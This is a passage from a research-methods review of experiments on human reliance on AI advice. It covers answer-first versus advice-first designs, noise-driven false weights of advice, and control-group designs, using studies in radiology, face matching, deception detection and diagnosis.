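| Anchoring on one's own answer | Follow it less | Follow it less | Remains if people only think of an answer |
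| Anchoring on the AI's answer | Follow it less | Follow it less | Weaker if everyone studies the case before the advice appears |
| Extra effort | Follow it as much or more | Follow it less | More time per case and better unaided answers |

Commitment and both kinds of anchoring would each make people agree less with the AI after answering first, so that result alone does not show why it happens.

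The weight of advice also can't show whether giving a first answer changes how people respond to advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reports an average weight of 0.51 and treats this as moderate anchoring on the AI. But in the same data, the experts' own independent assessments influenced their final estimates slightly more than the AI's advice did, so one could equally say they anchored on their own assessments.

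### Radiologists who rarely revised

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each of 40 dog X-rays. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those scoring at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags from the start. The other eight recorded provisional diagnoses, then revealed the AI's output and could revise them.

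Radiologists who saw the flags from the start accepted 71% of the flagged findings, and those who answered before seeing the flags accepted 65%. The two groups accepted almost the same share of unflagged findings, 7% and 8%.

The eight radiologists who answered first made 10,560 provisional judgements and revised only 70 of them. In 65 of these revisions, they switched to the AI's answer, which is about 5% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it. A researcher who looked only at the revisions would conclude that the AI had hardly any influence.

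The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the order mattered. The AI flagged about 11% of findings, so these eight radiologists made about 1,160 judgements on flagged findings. They added a flagged finding 47 times after seeing the AI's output, so they must have identified about 61% of the flagged findings before seeing it, and the advice raised their acceptance rate by 4 points. If the group that saw the flags from the start would also have identified 61% without help, the flags raised its rate by 10 points.

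With only 19 people, though, this estimate is very uncertain. Both acceptance rates have a standard error of 3 points, so the true difference between them could be anywhere from about −2 to 14 points. The p-value of 0.07 is one-sided, and the researchers had chosen a lenient significance level of 0.1. One or two unusually sceptical radiologists in the smaller group could have produced the whole gap.

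Fogliato and colleagues have better evidence from findings just below and just above the 60% confidence threshold. The AI's confidence was about the same for both groups, but only the findings above the threshold were flagged.

| AI's confidence | Identified by radiologists who saw the AI's output at once | Identified by radiologists who answered first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no flag | 20% | 25% |
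| 60–65%, flag | 48% | 40% |

After adjusting for the AI's confidence, the researchers estimate that a flag raised the chance of identifying a finding by 24 percentage points when it was visible from the start and by 11 percentage points when it appeared later (p < 0.01). This comparison is less sensitive to one group reporting more findings than the other, but it still relies on the same 19 people, so its standard errors may be too small.

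Extra effort probably doesn't explain the difference, because radiologists who answered first spent no longer on each image (a median of 139 seconds, compared with 152 for the others). Anchoring and commitment both fit the results better. On findings where radiologists normally agree, those who saw the AI's flags from the start were slightly more accurate when the AI was right (96% versus 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% versus 66%).

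Revising was also hard work because the radiologists had already completed a form with 33 findings and had to go back through it to change anything. Fogliato and colleagues point out that reopening a finished analysis takes mental effort, and cite research in which people who reversed a decision regretted it more even when the result improved. Revising is much easier when each case has one question and the screen asks whether to keep or change the answer, which may be one reason Chen and colleagues' radiologists switched four times as often.

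The effect also varied with urgency. The two groups accepted 67% and 65% of the flags for findings that needed urgent care, and 76% and 65% of the flags for other findings. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results, but it suggests that the order may matter less when people are already being careful.

### Faces, and advice that appears only on disagreement

In *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide whether two photographs showed the same man. In their second experiment, 86 people each judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's answer visible from the start, and 40 where they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The order of the three blocks varied. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs.

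When the AI contradicted them, people switched 43.58% of the time, far more often than the veterinary radiologists did. Final accuracy was 93.2% when people answered first and 92.3% (calculated from the paper's error rates) when they saw the advice at once, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both kinds of advice produced better answers than no advice.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to follow advice that contradicts an answer they have already given. When advice appeared, people who had answered first ended up agreeing with it on 44% of pairs, and people who saw it immediately agreed on 89%. These percentages are not comparable, because people who answered first saw advice only on pairs where they had disagreed with the AI, while the others saw it on every pair, including easy ones where they would have agreed with the AI anyway.

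A fair comparison has to include every pair. The paper's figures work out as follows:

| Per 100 face pairs | Answered first, advice only if contradicted | Advice at once |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 88.5 | 86.9 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Disagreed when the AI was right | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Disagreed when the AI was wrong | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Total agreement with the AI | 91.3 | 89.0 |

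People who answered before seeing the AI's advice ended up agreeing with it slightly more often than people who saw the advice at once, as Kokje and colleagues also acknowledge. Those who answered first initially disagreed with the AI on 15.4 of every 100 pairs, and switched to its answer on 6.7 of those 15.4 (44%). If people who saw the advice at once would also have disagreed on 15.4 pairs, it changed their answer on only about 4.4 of them, an inferred switch rate of 29%.

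The experiment also changed which cases came with advice, so this result does not prove that answering first makes people more willing to follow an AI. A message that appears on about 15% of pairs, and always signals a disagreement, is harder to overlook than one that appears on every pair. People who answered first also had no chance to revise their answer on pairs where they had made the same mistake as the AI. Separating the effect of timing from that of selective display would require another condition, in which people answered first and then saw the AI's answer on every pair.

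Kokje and colleagues also measured people's confidence after advice contradicted their answers. People felt more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted right advice, which may mean those who accepted it switched without being fully persuaded. However, the researchers didn't ask for confidence ratings when the advice appeared immediately, so they can't tell whether answering first caused this difference.

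### Forming an opinion without recording it

*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) changed the timing of advice without collecting a first answer. The study used clips from the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants discuss a cash prize and then secretly choose to split it or steal it. A contestant who steals when the other splits takes everything, so contestants have good reason to lie about what they will do.

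Participants watched 20 clips and estimated the chance that a contestant would steal. An algorithm flagged four of the clips, two as very likely to end in stealing and two as very unlikely, and three of the four flags were correct. One group of 202 people saw each flag before the clip, 191 saw it afterwards, and 204 saw no flags. The table shows people's average estimates for the clips that the algorithm could flag.

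| Group | Clips flagged "very unlikely" | Clips flagged "very likely" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags shown | 37.4% | 43.7% | 6.3 points |
| Flag before the clip | 26.7% | 64.7% | 38.0 points |
| Flag after the clip | 36.3% | 52.5% | 16.2 points |

Even without flags, people gave somewhat higher estimates for the clips that the algorithm classified as suspicious than for the others. Early flags widened this gap by about 32 points and late ones by about 10, so the advice had roughly three times as much influence when it came first. The sample was over thirty times as large as the veterinary study's.

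The people who saw flags late were first asked only to think about their guess, and they entered their one answer on the next screen, with the flag in view. Commitment to a recorded answer therefore can't explain the result. Extra effort is also an unlikely explanation, because the timing of the flags didn't affect how long people spent on each clip.

The researchers favour confirmation bias as the explanation, meaning that people interpret later evidence as supporting what they already believe. An early flag can affect how a viewer interprets a contestant's nervous smile, while a viewer who sees the flag late weighs it against an opinion she has already formed. The timing didn't change how accurate people thought the algorithm was, but those who saw flags late were more confident in their own ability.

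People who saw flags late also watched the clip on one screen and answered on another. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used each layout in half of the no-flag conditions, and the layout made no detectable difference to predictions or accuracy. But people without flags had no new information to check against the clip, while someone who has just learned that the algorithm suspects a contestant might want to watch it again. In most before-and-after studies the X-ray or transcript stays on the screen, so late advice may have more influence there.

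Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also list 13 earlier studies. In their reading, advice affected decisions in all nine studies where people saw it before answering and in none of the four where they saw it afterwards. This is weak evidence, because the studies range from radiology to restaurant inspections and differ in much more than timing. In other experiments, including Kokje and colleagues', people did change their answers when advice came after their first answer.

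### When the first answer changes the advice

A first answer can also affect the AI, as it may have done in the donation experiment. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 wrote down their diagnoses and next steps, pasted them into the AI with the case, and could revise them after reading its response.

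Doctors who saw the AI's advice first scored 85%. Those who answered before seeing it scored 75% initially and 82% afterwards. The estimated difference between the two orders was 3 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 points, so it can't show that the order makes no difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when they saw the advice first (interval 1.1 to 16).

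Everett and colleagues suspect that AI advice is more persuasive when it comes first, but the two groups also received different advice. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% of the time when the AI did. The AI was instructed to disregard the doctor's answer, but it didn't always do so. Doctors who went first may therefore have improved less because the AI repeated more of their own ideas to them, even if they were just as willing to accept new ones.

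The groups differed in other ways too. All six doctors who failed to follow the instructions were in the group that answered first, and the AI left out its comparison of the two opinions in 10% of that group's cases. The researchers also randomised whole sessions of up to five doctors, which protects less well against chance differences than randomising individuals.

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* that people can anchor human advisers too. People who have thought hard about a decision have their own conclusion in mind and are more likely to mention it when they ask for advice. Researchers who want to know how a first answer affects the *person* should therefore use advice prepared in advance.

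### Experiments in which answering first helped

*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) found that people benefited much more from AI if they answered first. The researchers gave 130 people two well-known puzzles with tempting wrong answers, each with five options. One group had no AI. A second could consult ChatGPT straight away by clicking on prepared questions. A third could try each puzzle alone first, then consult ChatGPT in the same way. Nearly everyone in the third group gave a first answer, though this was optional.

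| Group | People | Correct answers | Questions put to ChatGPT, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 33% | – |
| ChatGPT available at once | 41 | 49% | 0.63 |
| Own answer first | 39 | 67% | 1.33 |

The 18-point difference between the two AI groups has a confidence interval from 2 to 34 points. People who answered first also asked the AI twice as many questions, and its responses were always right, so they may have done better mainly because they consulted it more often. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what makes people ask for advice than about how they respond to advice that everyone sees. It also can't show whether answering first helps people reject bad advice, because the AI never gave any.

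The exclusions could also have affected the result. Hussein Keke and colleagues started with 150 people and removed 20, mostly for misreporting whether they had used ChatGPT. If the groups began with 50 people each, all 20 came from the two AI groups, and the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Researchers should avoid excluding people for behaviour that the experiment itself could have influenced.

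Older studies of advice also give some support to answering first. Sniezek and Buckley compared judges who chose before receiving advice with judges who saw it first. Yaniv et al. (2012) distinguish revising your own opinion from combining other people's opinions when you have none. In one study in *Pushing away from representative advice*, people's confidence in the advice helped to explain why those who saw it first adjusted away from it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, people who decided first were more accurate. They were less influenced by bad advice and didn't push back against good advice, and both orders led to better decisions than no advice.

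This is the opposite of what Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found for good advice. The results may differ because people react differently to a number they could have thought of themselves than to a warning from an algorithm that can supposedly detect something they can't. No experiment described here tests this explanation directly.

The evidence on whether answering first reduces overreliance, meaning following wrong AI advice, is less clear than researchers sometimes suggest. A 2021 experiment on nutrition choices by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos is often cited, including by Fogliato and colleagues, as evidence that it does. But Kokje and colleagues point out that the experiment combined the results for on-demand advice with those for other ways of presenting it. The pooled result can show that making people think before they accept advice reduces overreliance, but not how much a first answer contributes.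 Fogliato and colleagues also summarise two other experiments, both with lay participants. Answering first marginally improved predictions in one and made no detectable difference in the other.

Overall, whether people answer before seeing the advice seems to affect how often they follow an AI more than how accurate they become. This is plausible because someone who follows advice less avoids some of the AI's mistakes but also misses some of its correct answers, so the net effect on accuracy depends on how good the AI is. The algorithm in the game-show study was much better than its users at judging the clips, so those who gave its early flags more weight became more accurate. With a weaker AI, the same behaviour would have made them less accurate. The effect also varies too much between studies for a standard correction, such as adding 10 points to every switch rate.

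### Randomising the request

To measure the elicitation effect in her own study, a researcher can randomise whether participants give an initial answer before seeing the advice. Both groups then see the same advice on the same cases and give a final answer. She can compare how often the two groups' final answers match the AI's, separately for right and wrong advice, and how accurate those answers are. She can't compare how often participants switch to the AI's answer, because she knows who initially disagreed with it only in the group that gave initial answers.

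Two groups are enough to show whether asking for an initial answer changes the final answers of people who get advice. But a first attempt could improve those answers even without advice. To separate this from a change in the response to advice, the researcher needs to randomise the advice too, which gives four groups. Here is an example with invented accuracy rates:

| | No advice | Advice | Effect of advice |
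|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answer not requested | 60% | 68% | 8 points |
| Initial answer requested | 61% | 65% | 4 points |

Asking for an initial answer halved the effect of the advice, so the elicitation effect is −4 points. A researcher who compared only the two advised groups would have found a difference of −3 points, because answering twice raised accuracy by 1 point on its own.

If each person judges one case, comparing two groups requires about 940 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 71% and 65% in the veterinary study. Detecting a difference of the same size between two *effects*, as in the four-group design, requires about 7,500 people in total. More cases per person would reduce these numbers, but a study with a few dozen people could miss a large elicitation effect.

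A cheaper option is to have each person answer first on some cases and see the advice immediately on others, chosen at random. Each person's general willingness to follow an AI then largely cancels out of the comparison. But people who have to answer first on some cases may start forming an opinion first on all of them, which would hide part of the effect. Grouping the two kinds of cases into separate blocks, in random order, makes this easier to check because the researcher can analyse the first block alone.

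The researcher should also keep everything else the same in both groups. The advice should appear on every case, not only after disagreements, and the case should stay visible alongside it. Changing an answer should take no more work than giving one. If the initial answer would not affect anyone's pay or reputation outside the study, the researcher should tell participants that nobody will judge them for changing it.

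An extra group can help show why answering first changes how people respond to advice. Its members study the case for as long as the people who answer first, but record nothing before they see the advice. If they follow the advice more than people who recorded an answer, the likely reason is that recording an answer commits people to it. If they follow it less than people who saw it immediately, studying the case first must matter even without a recorded answer, as it seems to have done in the game-show experiment.

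Randomising whether people are asked for a first answer matters less if they will always answer first in practice. For other settings, the initial answers can provide a baseline for both groups. Suppose that 70% of the initial answers match the AI's, and that the final answers match in 79% of cases in the group that answered first and 82% in the group that saw the advice immediately. If nobody moved away from the AI's answer, the first group switched in 9 of every 30 disagreements, or 30%. Because assignment was random, the second group would probably also have disagreed with the AI in about 30 of every 100 cases without advice. The advice changed the answer in 12 of those, so the inferred switch rate is 40%.

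## Separating the effect of advice from second thoughts

A participant who switches to the AI's answer might have changed her mind anyway. A before-and-after study without a control group counts every such change as an effect of the AI's advice. The size of this error depends on how often people change their answers without advice.

### Why answers change without advice

Someone who reads a census profile again may notice an occupation she had skipped over. A second look should make answers more accurate, at least if the first was rushed. Answers can also change for no particular reason. A person who is unsure whether a house is worth $300,000 or $350,000 may say one now and the other in ten minutes. If people judge many other cases before answering again, practice or tiredness can also change their answers.

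People may also change an answer because they think the researcher wants them to, which psychologists call a demand effect. A researcher who asks the same question twice can seem to hint that the first answer was wrong. If she shows an AI's answer in between, cooperative participants may feel they ought to use it.

### How much repeated answers vary

Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, showed 113 people 80 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants went through the whole set three times in one session of about 23 minutes, without advice. They were right on 81.8% of pairs the first time and 81.0% the second time, so practice did not help. But they were right *both* times on only 71.2%. From these three figures we can work out how many answers changed:

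| First answer | Per 100 pairs | Changed the second time | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 81.8 | 10.6 | 13% |
| Wrong | 18.2 | 9.8 | 54% |
| All | 100 | 20.4 | 20% |

Participants changed a fifth of their answers, and accuracy stayed almost the same. They also shifted toward answering "same person", from 53% of pairs in the first round to 59% in the second.

A longer gap between the two ratings made little difference. In a second experiment, 83 people did the task once a week for three weeks. The correlation between a person's first and second ratings of the same pairs was 0.65, compared with 0.69 in the single session, so most of the inconsistency appeared within minutes. Radiologists may be more consistent than online volunteers, but they too judge visual details that can look different on another day.

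People change their answers much less when they can still see their first answer and changing it takes effort. The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's flags moved away from the AI's answer on 5 of their 10,560 provisional judgements.

Estimates of quantities do not seem to improve with repetition either. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 51 students to date 40 historical events and then, without warning, to date them again. Their estimates were typically off by about 130 years, and the second ones were less than half a year closer.

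In another experiment, second guesses were less accurate than first guesses. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) repeated a 2008 study by Vul and Pashler in which people answered eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They were then unexpectedly asked for a second, *different* guess to each question. Among 471 students who guessed again immediately, the average squared error rose from 589 to 615. Among 140 who guessed again three weeks later, it rose from 517 to 589. Vul and Pashler had also found second guesses less accurate. Asking for a different answer probably contributed, since it made people change guesses they would otherwise have kept.

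### A false weight of advice

For numerical answers, inconsistency alone can look like movement towards the advice. Suppose a person has an underlying judgement, m, and that each answer she gives differs from it by a random amount, e₁ for the initial answer and e₂ for the final one. Both have a standard deviation of 10 and are unrelated to each other. The advice lies at a distance D from her underlying judgement, and D varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 20. She ignores the advice completely. Then:

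- gap = advice − initial answer = D − e₁
- movement = final answer − initial answer = e₂ − e₁

The same error, e₁, appears in both lines. If her initial answer happens to be 10 too low, the advice seems 10 further above her view than it really is. Her final answer will also be 10 higher on average, because the same error is unlikely to recur, so she seems to have moved towards the advice even if it had no effect on her.

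The regression weight is the covariance of movement and gap divided by the variance of the gap. The covariance equals the variance of e₁, 10² = 100, and the variance of the gap is 20² + 10² = 500. The weight is therefore 100/500, or 0.2, even though the advice had no influence. Calculating a weight of advice for each case doesn't solve the problem. If the errors are normally distributed, the average movement is a fifth of the gap whether the gap is large or small.

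The false weight grows with the noise in people's answers and shrinks when the advice is further away:

| Noise in each answer | Spread of the advice | False weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.06 |

These amounts of noise are realistic. Steegen and colleagues also report the squared error of the average of each person's two guesses. In the immediate group it was 541, which is 61 less than the mean of the two guesses' separate squared errors, 589 and 615. The squared error of an average is always lower than the mean squared error by a quarter of the squared difference between the guesses, so the squared difference was about 244, and a typical pair of guesses was 16 percentage points apart. That corresponds to noise of about 11 points in each guess.

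We can use the same regression to calculate the weight an AI would have received if it had known every right answer but nobody had seen its advice. The weight is 0.19 for the immediate group and 0.26 for the group that waited three weeks. In Vul and Pashler's original data, it would have been 0.24 and 0.41. All four figures are probably too high for an ordinary advice study because participants were told to give a different guess.

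Studies of human advice found average weights of 0.2 to 0.3, which are close to what noise alone could produce. But noise can't fully explain them, because many participants kept exactly their original number or adopted exactly the advisor's, and random error would rarely produce either.

When advice does influence people, noise still raises the regression weight, but subtracting the false weight overcorrects. Suppose people move 30% of the way from their underlying judgement towards the advice. With noise of 10 and a spread of 20, the regression weight is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.44. Subtracting the false weight of 0.2 leaves 0.24, which the researcher has to divide by 1 − 0.2 to recover 0.3.

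### False switches

When there are only two options, a participant who disagrees with the AI and then changes their answer always ends up agreeing with it. If 10% of answers flip at random, 10% of disagreement cases will therefore look like switches. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, participants initially disagreed with the AI on 370 cases and agreed with it on 630. Random flips would produce 37 apparent switches, but also 63 changes away from the AI's answer, so agreement would fall from 630 to 604.

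Researchers can quickly check existing data for random flipping by counting how often people give up an answer that the AI agreed with. If they hardly ever do, random flipping is probably rare. The check can underestimate flipping, though, because hearing that the AI agrees may stop people from changing their minds.

The problem is worse in practice because people change wrong answers more often than right ones. In the face-matching experiment, they changed 54% of their wrong answers but only 13% of their right ones. Many wrong answers were slips on pairs that the person would usually get right, so people tended to correct them. If an AI were right on 90% of these pairs, with its errors spread at random, and nobody saw its answers, participants would still disagree with it on 24.6 of every 100 pairs and then "switch" to its answer on 9.9 of those, a switch rate of 40%.

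People would even seem to use this invisible AI's advice with discernment, correcting 54% of their errors when it was right and keeping 87% of their correct answers when it was wrong. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, where people could see the AI's advice, the figures were only 34% and 80%. This comparison is a reason for caution about studies in which people judge each case afresh the second time, but it has little bearing on studies in which the first answer stays on the screen.

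A threshold for counting changes only partly excludes random ones. Vodrahalli and colleagues used a threshold of 3.5% of the scale and found changes in 34% to 54.5% of responses, depending on the task. If each answer contained random error with a standard deviation of 2% of the scale, about 22% of responses would pass that threshold without any advice. Their comparison of AI and human labels is safer because the same noise should affect both groups.

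### A second-answer control group

The most direct way to separate the effect of advice from second thoughts is to randomly assign some participants to a control group that answers each case twice without seeing the AI's advice. The researcher still needs the AI's answer to every case, to find where these participants' first answers differed from the AI's and count how often they switched to its answer without having seen it.

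If advised participants switch to the AI's answer in 44% of disagreement cases and controls do so in 10%, the advice raises the switching rate by 34 percentage points on average. If the advice never stops anyone from switching, it causes 34 of every 100 people to switch, which is 38% of the 90 who would otherwise have kept their own answer. If it does stop some people, it must cause more than 34 others to switch to produce the same average effect.

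If the cases are independent, 370 disagreement cases in each group give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 28 to 40 points. Reducing the control group to 100 cases widens the interval to 26 to 42 points. A small control group can therefore be enough when spontaneous changes are rare.

The researcher has to calculate how often the controls changed their answers using only cases where their first answer differed from the AI's. In the face-matching example, the controls changed 20% of their answers overall, but the right figure to subtract was 40%, their rate in these disagreement cases. She should also calculate this rate separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. For questions with more than two options, she should count only switches to the answer the AI gave.

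*Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) measures second thoughts in two ways. In the study, 189 students estimated distances between European capitals. For the first ten distances, all of them made an estimate, were told to think about it, and then estimated again without advice. For the next 20, two groups saw an earlier participant's estimate before answering again, while a third group continued without advice. The first ten distances show how much each person revises without advice, and the third group shows whether this changes with practice.

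Apart from the advice, controls must have the same reasons to change their answers as the advised group. They should see the case again for about as long, get the same question in the same words and be paid in the same way. If the advised group sees its first answer on the screen, the controls should too. Subtracting the controls' changes from the advised group's then removes the effects of random changes, practice, and any pressure to change an answer just because the researcher asked again.

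It doesn't remove second thoughts that the advice itself provokes. Herzog and Hertwig told another 50 students to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. Averaging each student's two estimates reduced the error by 4.1%, compared with 0.3% among those who had just estimated twice. Averaging a student's first estimate with another person's reduced it by 7.1%. The second estimates by themselves were not reliably better than the first. An AI that contradicts someone may prompt the same kind of rethinking, which could improve the person's answer even if the AI's answer is useless. A hospital that only wants better diagnoses should count this improvement as an effect of the advice, but a researcher who wants to know whether people use the information in the AI's answer should not.

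### Varying the advice

A researcher can measure the influence of what the AI says by showing different advice to people with the same initial answer. Suppose everyone starts at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100 and is randomly assigned to see advice of either 50 or 90. If the first group's final answers average 44 and the second group's average 56, a 40-point difference in advice produced a 12-point difference in answers, which is a weight of 0.3. Second thoughts would have moved both groups equally, so they cancel out, and the researcher needs neither a control group nor a division to correct for noise.

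Vodrahalli and colleagues randomly shifted their advice in this way, though their aim was to make it more varied and less accurate. For each participant and question, they left the advice unchanged with a probability of 50%, moved it towards the correct end of the scale by a fifth of the scale's width with a probability of 25%, and moved it the same distance the other way with a probability of 25%. Some people therefore saw advice that was two fifths of the scale away from what others saw on the same question, and comparing their final answers would give a weight free of the noise problem. Their published weights divide each person's movement by that person's own gap, so noise in the initial answers can still affect them.

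With choices, the researcher can randomize whether the AI agrees or disagrees. Here are invented results for people who first answered no:

| What they saw next | Share who finished on yes |
|---|---|
| No advice | 10% |
| The AI says yes | 44% |
| The AI says no | 4% |

The AI's answer made a difference of 40 points, with 34 coming from contradicting people and 6 from reassuring people who would otherwise have changed their minds. A study with only the last two groups would measure the 40-point difference but couldn't separate these two effects.

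Varying the advice means showing some people answers that the AI didn't really give. Participants would be right to object if the researcher had told them that the AI gave those answers, and experts may notice that the advice is strange. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using the real outputs of two AI models that disagree.

### Advice that contains no information

A third kind of comparison group sees advice that its members know is worthless, such as a randomly generated number. This group cannot replace the controls, because even worthless advice can influence people's answers. *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which people moved their estimates towards advice that the researchers had introduced as useless. The effect remained after the analysis accounted for any deliberate use of the advice.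 The researchers attribute it to anchoring, which they found was equally strong whatever the quality of the advice.

A researcher who subtracts the movement towards useless advice therefore removes the effect of seeing any number as well as second thoughts. Suppose people give a weight of 0.40 to the AI's advice and 0.25 to random numbers, and controls who see no number have a false weight of 0.15 when the researcher compares their answers with advice at similar distances. Of the AI's 0.40, about 0.15 then comes from second thoughts, 0.10 from having any number on the screen, and 0.15 from treating the AI as a source of information. Without the controls, the researcher would know only that people gave the AI 0.15 more weight than they gave random numbers.

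Anchoring is part of a tool's total effect on decisions in practice, so random numbers are the wrong baseline for measuring that effect. They are more useful for testing whether people respond to the quality of advice or just to its presence.

### Cases on which the AI gives no advice

A study could include its own comparison by having the AI sometimes withhold advice. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, 242 people got no advice on two of their eight financial decisions, picked at random from decisions 3 to 6, but could still change their choice. The researchers had prepared advice for every possible choice, so it would be possible to count how often people switched to the option the AI would have recommended without seeing the advice.

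They do not report how often people changed their answers on these 484 occasions, but their averages give a clue. Across decisions 3 to 6, accuracy rose between the first and final answers from 72% to 91% in the group that always got advice, and from 73% to 83% in the group that got it on only half of them. If advice helped both groups equally, accuracy on the unadvised decisions rose by only about 1 point, though rounding alone could shift this by 3 points in either direction. By the same reasoning, the final answer on an unadvised decision would have taken about 3 seconds, since the average was 43 seconds in the group that always got advice and 23 seconds in the other.

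Three seconds is too short to reconsider a choice between five investments, so most people probably just confirmed the choice already filled in. The instructions may have encouraged this by saying that the AI would give advice only when it was highly valuable, so participants could take a lack of advice to mean that their answer was fine. These cases would show what happens when this particular AI gives no advice, and probably understate how often people would change an answer if they had to study the question again.

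The experiment also checked for demand effects. Its instructions told the group with the selective AI that any recommendation would be "high-confidence, high-value input", which might have made people feel obliged to accept it. Wolczynski and colleagues argue against this explanation. Among people who rated their financial skill highly and had first chosen a poor option, acceptance before the AI first withheld advice was 61% in the selective AI group, compared with 57% at the same stage in the group that always got advice. The instructions also didn't raise acceptance among people less confident in their skill.

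The first of these comparisons is weak because it is based on few decisions. Given 57% acceptance in the other group, the standard error means that acceptance in the group with the selective AI could have been anywhere from about 33% to 83%. The check also covers only differences in pressure between the groups. Both groups had to revisit every question after the AI's message and were told they could update their choice. Any pressure this created would cancel out when comparing the groups but could still inflate the acceptance rate in each.

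Pressure to follow the AI is hard to remove by any of these methods. A control group that gets no AI advice doesn't feel this pressure, so subtracting the control group's result leaves it in the estimated effect of advice. Varying the advice doesn't remove it either, because people who feel obliged to agree will follow whatever advice they get. Researchers can reduce the pressure by telling participants that the advice may be wrong and that keeping an answer is as acceptable as changing it. Paying for accuracy also helps, because participants then earn less if they follow bad advice out of politeness.

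## A full study examined: AI advice on spotting lies

The lie-detection experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues combines a before-and-after design with separate groups. Each participant guessed who was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess and chose between the two. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the AI was and whether participants knew its accuracy. They published their full instructions, so readers can check what participants knew at each step.

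### From game show to experiment

The material comes from *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show, and dates from 1956 to 1959. Three contestants all claim to be the same person, for example an army captain who has climbed the highest peaks on five continents. The host reads out a signed statement of facts about the real captain, and four judges question the contestants. The real captain must answer truthfully, but the two impostors may lie. All three share $250 for every judge who guesses wrong, so even the real captain gains by being hard to recognise. In the captain's session, a judge asks how high Mount Whitney is. Number One says 14,496 feet, Number Two 14,400 and Number Three 20,000. It is about 14,500 feet, so a reader who knows this can probably rule out Number Three.

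The researchers transcribed 195 sessions. They dropped those where most judges had relied on something a transcript doesn't capture, such as tan lines or an accent, and those where the judges' reasons were unclear. Their AI picked the right contestant in 74 of the remaining 132 transcripts, or 56%.

Two of the four researchers had built this AI earlier, using GPT-4, and described it in *To Tell The Truth* (Hazra and Majumder, 2023). GPT-4 first labelled each exchange by whether the answers fitted the signed statement and whether they were ambiguous, overconfident or only half true. It then read the labelled conversation and chose a contestant. On 150 sessions, including some that the judges had solved from how contestants looked or sounded, the system was right 39.3% of the time and the show's judges 41.3%. The 56% therefore depends partly on which sessions the researchers kept.

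GPT-4, released in 2023, and Gemini 1.5 Flash were both replaced by newer models long ago, so neither model's results show what AI can do now. Markowitz and Levine (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash in 12 studies in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*. Its best accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about feelings towards friends, where guessing would score 50%. The model's age matters less than usual in Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment, because they set the AI's accuracy themselves by choosing transcripts. The participants' attitudes may be more dated. They typically expected the AI to be right on three transcripts out of five, and people used to better systems might expect more and switch more often.

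The 545 participants, all in the United States, read five transcripts, guessed after each one and said how confident they were. They then rated how difficult each transcript was. They learned that an AI had judged the same transcripts only after giving these answers. For each transcript, they saw their own guess and the AI's and chose which to submit. Some also read how accurate the AI had been, for instance that it had been right on one of the five, "which is equal to a 20% accuracy rate".

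Since nobody knew that help was coming, the prospect of advice couldn't make the initial guesses more careless or more careful.

### What participants did with the AI's guesses

| AI's accuracy | Told the accuracy? | Initial guesses right | Switches per 100 decisions | Final guesses right | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5 | 25.5% | −4.6 |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6 | 25.1% | −0.4 |
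| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3 | 37.5% | −2.2 |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1 | 44.0% | +2.2 |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9 | 47.9% | +10.4 |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9 | 46.2% | +10.0 |

(Bhattacharya and colleagues describe the −0.4 as a gain of 0.4 points, but their own accuracy rates show a small loss.)

People who didn't know the AI's accuracy switched to its answer about equally often whether the AI was good or bad. Those who knew its accuracy switched less often when it was 20% or 40% accurate, and about as often when it was 60% accurate. The researchers conclude that a poor AI can make people worse at spotting lies than they would be alone if they don't know how accurate it is, and that disclosing its accuracy prevents this.

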